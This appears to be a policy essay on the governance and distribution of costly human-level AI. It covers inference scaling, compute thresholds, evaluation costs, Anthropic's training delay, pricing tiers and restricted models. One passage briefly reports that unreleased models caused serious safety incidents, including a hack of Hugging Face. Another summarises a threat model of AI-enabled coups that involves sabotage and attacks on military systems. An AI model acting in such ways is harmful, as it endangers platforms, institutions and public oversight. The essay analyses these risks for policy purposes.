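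Inference is harder to monitor than training. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but inference can be spread across many data centres, so Ord expects governments to have more trouble tracking the best models. A customer could also divide a big job among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of computation, but warns that these may become too similar. High costs would make heavy use easy to notice only if someone were required to keep records and share them.

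### Developers would use it first

A developer might not sell the expensive system at all. In a comment on Kidd's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a high running cost is a reason to keep a model private. The developer can keep training cheaper successors on the model's best answers until the cost falls from 1,000 times the normal level to the normal level, and only then release one. The whole costly period would take place inside the company, and the cheap system would surprise everyone else.

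Ord has the same concern about inference used during training. If policymakers and the public can't try the best models, they will pay less attention to them and be more shocked when they are eventually released. He reads the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight only when a developer puts a model on the European market. Ansari cites legal research that finds the Act also covers most internal use, but notes that its requirements for internal use are undeveloped.

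*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. Its more than two dozen sources said that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The report shows that outsiders may have to rely on leaks to learn what the best models can do. The companies were holding the unreleased models back because they had struggled to make them safe, so the report isn't evidence that high costs keep models private.

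The time before a release can also be dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Rules based on training computation

Current rules use training computation to identify the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26, as did an American executive order that President Trump revoked. According to Ansari, no threshold rule in the EU, the United States or Britain attaches obligations to inference.

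Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference. That model would fall below both thresholds. Ord warned that inference scaling could derail this approach to governance in the version of his essay that Forethought published in February 2025. By October, he expected inference scaling only to complicate the approach.

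MIRI's data support the milder wording. If offsetting each tenfold cut in training computation takes 14 times as many tokens, as it did on the science test, offsetting a thousandfold cut would take about 2,700 times as many, so Ord's 10,000 is a reasonable guess. But extra tokens stopped helping after a certain point, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget, so most models probably can't offset a thousandfold cut with any number of tokens.

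A tenfold difference is more realistic, and it could be enough to get around a threshold. A developer could stay just under the EU's limit and pay 14 times as much for inference, much less than the hundredfold excess in the example. MIRI's analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, the method behind o3-preview's most expensive results.

Regulators can partly fix this. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the AI Act's requirements, already tells them to account for inference. Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or basing rules on what a model can do with a large inference budget. He notes that the AI Act would allow rules based on capability but SB 53 would not.

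### The cost of testing at full strength

Rules based on a model's abilities need tests that show what it can do when someone spends heavily on running it, but most tests don't show this. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to about 14. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens, so a test with a fixed limit may underestimate each generation by more than the last.

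Such tests are already expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of one benchmark on a frontier model can cost up to $2,829. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that one Anthropic experiment, in which AI wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000, and notes that nobody could repeat such experiments hundreds of times. The AI in the example would cost $480,000 for a single 40-hour job, so testing it on 100 such jobs, with five attempts at each, would cost $240 million. AISI adds that rapid releases leave less time for testing even as the tests get longer.

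A government could easily afford one $480,000 demonstration, which might convince ministers that the ability exists. But it wouldn't show how often the AI fails or which other jobs it can do. AISI is developing ways to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, which would help if the predictions hold for abilities that appear only at high budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report performance across a range of budgets, to show what rich and poor organisations could each do. When prices are falling, results at high budgets also show what poorer organisations will be able to do later.

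### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely, but that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

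The AI Futures Project expects this to make little difference. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait in place would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

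A high price would act more like the waiting period than like the postponed training run, because it would limit how much AI a company could use in its own research. AI researchers that cost $10,000 an hour would add little until their price fell a long way. Unlike a waiting period, which bans that use, a high price would still allow it where the work was valuable enough. Lifland's estimates come from a model of deliberate delays, so they don't measure how long high costs would hold back dangerous capabilities. They do suggest that delaying one part of development achieves little if research continues everywhere else.

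High costs have an advantage over a voluntary delay because they affect every developer without any agreement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited two years by itself would lose its lead. High costs would slow its rivals too, though they would least affect whichever developer had the most chips.

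One commenter on that post asks whether Anthropic's delay is real, which outsiders can't check. The commenter suggests that the company might have just finished pre-training other models and already planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training.

### What fits in two years and in nine

The table compares the two gap lengths with how long some measures have taken or might take. Ansari's estimates are rough categories rather than forecasts for particular projects.

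| Measure | Time needed | Fits in two years? | Fits in nine years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing outside evaluators inside one willing company | Less than three months (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Expanding monitoring tools that already exist | 2–3 years (Ansari) | Barely | Yes |
| Passing and applying a law like the EU's AI Act | More than four years | No | Yes |
| Developing monitoring tools that need new research | 5–10 years (Ansari) | No | Probably |
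| Learning to build superintelligent AI safely | "Many years" (Lifland) | No | Perhaps |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. An executive order is faster but easier to undo. President Biden signed one on AI in October 2023, and it lasted less than 15 months.

The last row is the most disputed. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, a two-year gap would be useful mainly for putting rules in place that could provide more time.

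Safety researchers could study the human-level AI itself rather than a weaker predecessor, but they could afford little of its time. With $10 million, a research group could buy 833 hours of its work, less than half of one person's working year. Over nine years, researchers could study several generations of cheaper models and correct their early mistakes.

A short gap could also end suddenly. A company that spends $10 billion a year on running the AI could afford about 400 full-time copies at $12,000 an hour. If the price fell tenfold a year, it could afford about 4,000 after one year and 42,000 after two, so nine-tenths of the increase would come in the second year. If the company also quadrupled its spending each year, it could afford about 670,000 copies after two years. A government that waited for large numbers of copies before acting would have only months left.

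The gap could be shorter than two years. MIRI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index has fallen 73-fold a year. At that rate, a system that was 100 times too expensive would become affordable in 13 months. The estimate varies widely with the method, though, and one version of it is 27-fold a year.

### Making use of the time

Governments would first need to know that the costly period had begun. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and that evaluators with roughly the same access as employees check the companies' safety practices. Lifland supports both ideas. Ord wants companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them. For a costly system, the most useful additional figures would be the price of an hour of its work and the number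 of hours the company uses for AI research. These would show how close the system was to being affordable and whether its work was already making its cost fall faster.

Companies could also make high-budget testing affordable by running the tests on their own chips under an evaluator's supervision. Evaluators would learn more about a costly system from a few dozen long jobs at several spending levels than from thousands of cheap questions. If companies set aside some computation for safety researchers, the researchers could run experiments they could never afford at the public price.

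Work on a law on the scale of the AI Act would have to start before the first human-level system appeared. Legislators could write the law to take effect when AI can do a specified set of jobs at ten times human cost, whether or not the developer has released the system. It would then apply a year before the AI became as cheap as people if costs fell tenfold a year, or four and a half years before if costs fell at the slowest measured rate.

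## Who could use human-level AI while it is costly

A high price for human-level AI shuts out small users mainly because useful jobs are often too big for their budgets. At $12,000 an hour, a university laboratory with $100,000 can buy about eight hours, while a company with $100 million can buy about 8,300. A 40-hour job would cost $480,000, which is more than the laboratory has. If the price fell tenfold, the job would cost $48,000 and the laboratory could afford it, although the company could still buy 1,000 times as many hours.

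### One model, many levels of service

A developer pays only what its own AI costs to run, not the list price. At the 40% gross margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, an hour priced at $12,000 would cost the company about $7,200. This saving shrinks when chips are scarce, because the developer could have sold the hour to a customer. Deciding who gets the chips and being able to use a model before anyone else are bigger advantages.

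Governments and large companies can afford long runs. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best models could handle tasks about seven times as long when the limit was 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. At $40 per million tokens, a run costs up to $2,000 with the larger limit and up to $100 with the smaller one. Someone who can spend only $100 on each task gets much less capability from the same model.

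Developers sell AI at different levels of reasoning effort, model size and speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max". In ChatGPT, "GPT-6 Pro" runs on Astra, while "GPT-6" runs on Sol, a smaller model that costs a fifth as much per token. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in the cheapest mode and $120 in the fastest, and the fastest mode's price will rise to $240 in March 2027.

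### Price, capacity and permission

A customer may be unable to use a model because it costs too much, because the provider has too few chips, or because the developer won't sell it to them. Falling prices solve only the first problem.

The table gives standard prices per million tokens in late 2026. Those for Opus and Sonnet come from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Model | Who can buy it | Input | Output |
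|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved security users | $20 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | Approved life scientists | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General customers | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General customers | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General customers | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General customers | $2 | $10 |
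| GPT-6 Luna | General customers | $0.10 | $0.50 |

At these prices, most professionals in rich countries can afford the best public models for ordinary tasks. Price mainly keeps people from doing the largest runs. The 130 billion tokens OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof would cost $5.2 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, more than almost any mathematics department could spend on one problem.

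When chips are short, money doesn't always buy enough computing capacity. Reuters' *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026) reports that Meta, one of the world's richest companies, asked Google for more capacity than Google could provide. IANS's *Google restricts Meta's access to Gemini AI capacity amid computing constraints* (2026) adds that the limits began around March, delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects and led Meta to urge employees to use fewer tokens. Google and Meta are competitors, so a shortage may not have been the only reason for the limits, but other Google customers also faced limits, though less severe ones.

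Smaller companies have similar trouble. The analyst Nick Patience reports a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The survey counted both capacity shortages and the limits of customers' plans, so some of these companies could have solved the problem by paying more.

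Mythos 5.2 is the clearest case of deliberate restriction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sends many questions on those subjects to older, weaker models instead. Security teams and life scientists must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

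Users still need approval to use Mythos 5, even though prices have fallen. Anthropic launched it in June at $10 and $50, which it described as less than half the price of the earlier Mythos Preview. The price has since fallen by another fifth.

Some restrictions last only a few months. The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to "a limited set of organizations". General customers could buy its successor by November. Other restrictions have no end date, such as the one Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Eadicicco reports that Anthropic has stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public while its safety and security measures catch up. Developers may also have commercial reasons to hold a model back,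 such as preventing rivals from training on its answers, and outsiders often can't tell which reason matters most.

### Power in a few hands

The most serious fear is that a small group could take power using AI that nobody else has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could happen even in an established democracy if AI becomes far better than top experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They expect developers to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and to release the rest only after a delay. A chief executive or head of state could still demand unrestricted access, citing productivity or national security.

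An early lead could also grow. The leading developer would do research faster with its AI, and it could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. The same could happen between countries. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that whoever seized power in the country with the best AI might eventually control much of the world.

Governments already influence who gets the best models. After a period when Mythos 5 was unavailable, Anthropic announced that export controls on the model had ended and that the company had restored access for a set of US organisations with the US government's approval. A country that depends on foreign AI could lose access, however much it can pay, because of a decision it has no say in.

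A high running cost would reduce the danger from a huge AI workforce more than the danger from one group having abilities that others lack. *AI-Enabled Coups* assumes that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI. At $12,000 an hour, $10 billion a year would pay for only about 95 copies working around the clock. That is far too few to replace an army or a civil service, so a leader would still need people's cooperation. But 95 copies might be enough to find weaknesses in military computer systems, especially if nobody on the other side could afford to run any.

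So far, no company has a long lead among released models. On Artificial Analysis' index in November, Anthropic had the top model, and OpenAI had just moved into second place, ahead of Google. Google's best model scored 60, and Anthropic's much cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 59. The companies' unreleased models could be further apart.

### How long everyone else has to wait

Open-weight models are the main reason to expect any monopoly to be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that open-weight models that run on consumer graphics cards trail the leading models by a year or less, and concludes from this that new abilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

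More recent evidence suggests that larger open models lag by several months. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. A rough check using ARC-AGI-3 gives a similar result. DeepSeek's October model scored 5.81%, a level the best verified score for any model had passed sometime between March and July, three to seven months earlier.

Someone who downloads an open model avoids the developer's restrictions and profit margin but still has to pay to run it. With a single graphics card, they may lack the computing power to use it well. At 50 tokens a second, writing the 57 million tokens that o3-preview used on one puzzle would take 13 days. Running many attempts at once would shorten this, but a data centre would still be much faster. If human-level AI is expensive because it needs enormous amounts of inference, an open version would at first help mainly those who already have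 plenty of chips.

Wide access also has dangers. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw it once people have downloaded it. These risks are part of the case for giving defenders access first. In the spring, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect important software, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. If open models match Mythos 5.2 in four to seven months, its users have about that long to fix the flaws it finds.

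### When last year's ability is not enough

Cheap access to an older model is enough for many purposes. A clinic that uses AI to summarise patients' records benefits just as much if another clinic has a better model. In a contest, though, the benefit to each side depends on how its AI compares with the other side's.

Software security shows how large that difference can be. On a test of finding known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and the older Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws like those in the test. A defender using the older model would find and repair 783, while an attacker using the newer one could find 896. At least 113 of the flaws the attacker found would still be unrepaired, even if the defender could use the older model for free.

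OpenAI's November release shows that a cheap model can catch up with the previous best model and still fall further behind the new one. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out at the same time, and the gap between OpenAI's cheaper model and its best one grew from about two points to about five. One release can't establish a trend, and the index is only a rough measure of usefulness.

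The newest model is worth much more for some jobs than for others. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, scored 21.3%. But Opus scored slightly higher on one measure of office work. A company that needed only that kind of work would gain little from paying for Fable.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days, so the leader's horizon is about 2.6 times as long as that of a model six months behind. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at six months, it would be almost seven times as long. The October DeepSeek model's score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been close to the record in July, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored more than ten times as high. Epoch AI's reply therefore works well for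 people who want to get a job done, but much less well for those who need to keep up with a rival.

### Public computing and subsidised access

Governments could buy chips for researchers who can't afford commercial prices. In 2023, a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. A smaller pilot began in 2024. Patience reports that Anthropic has committed to pay about $70 billion for computation over the next 12 months, about 160 times the proposed yearly budget.

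At $12,000 an hour, the yearly budget of the proposed American programme would buy 36,000 hours of human-level AI, or the work of 18 full-time researchers. This much time could be enough for useful independent tests, but not for general access across the country's universities. If the price fell a hundredfold, the same money would buy the work of 1,800 researchers.

In 2025, the European Commission announced a larger plan, with €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. That is about a third of Anthropic's commitments for a single year. Public chips can't run a closed model unless its developer cooperates, so most researchers would use them for open models that are several months old.

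Researchers need discounts or credits from the developers to use the newest models. Anthropic says academic and research discounts "may be available" but doesn't give amounts. Its batch service is half price for anyone who can wait for results. But discounts don't help if the provider has run out of capacity, or if the researcher needs a restricted model and can't get approval.

A government could try to match the leading companies through a single national project. Epoch AI estimates that an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could train a model with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. This would solve the problem of scale but put the best AI under a single authority. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends avoiding such centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. It instead recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several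 independent groups and that governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier.

Sharing of that kind requires guaranteed computing time as well as permission. If Anthropic reserved 1% of its computation for outside evaluators and researchers, that share would be worth about $700 million over the next year, more than the yearly budget of the proposed American programme. Researchers could use it on the newest models even when paying customers were short of capacity. Anthropic would lose some sales, so it would probably do this on a large scale only if its competitors had to do the same.
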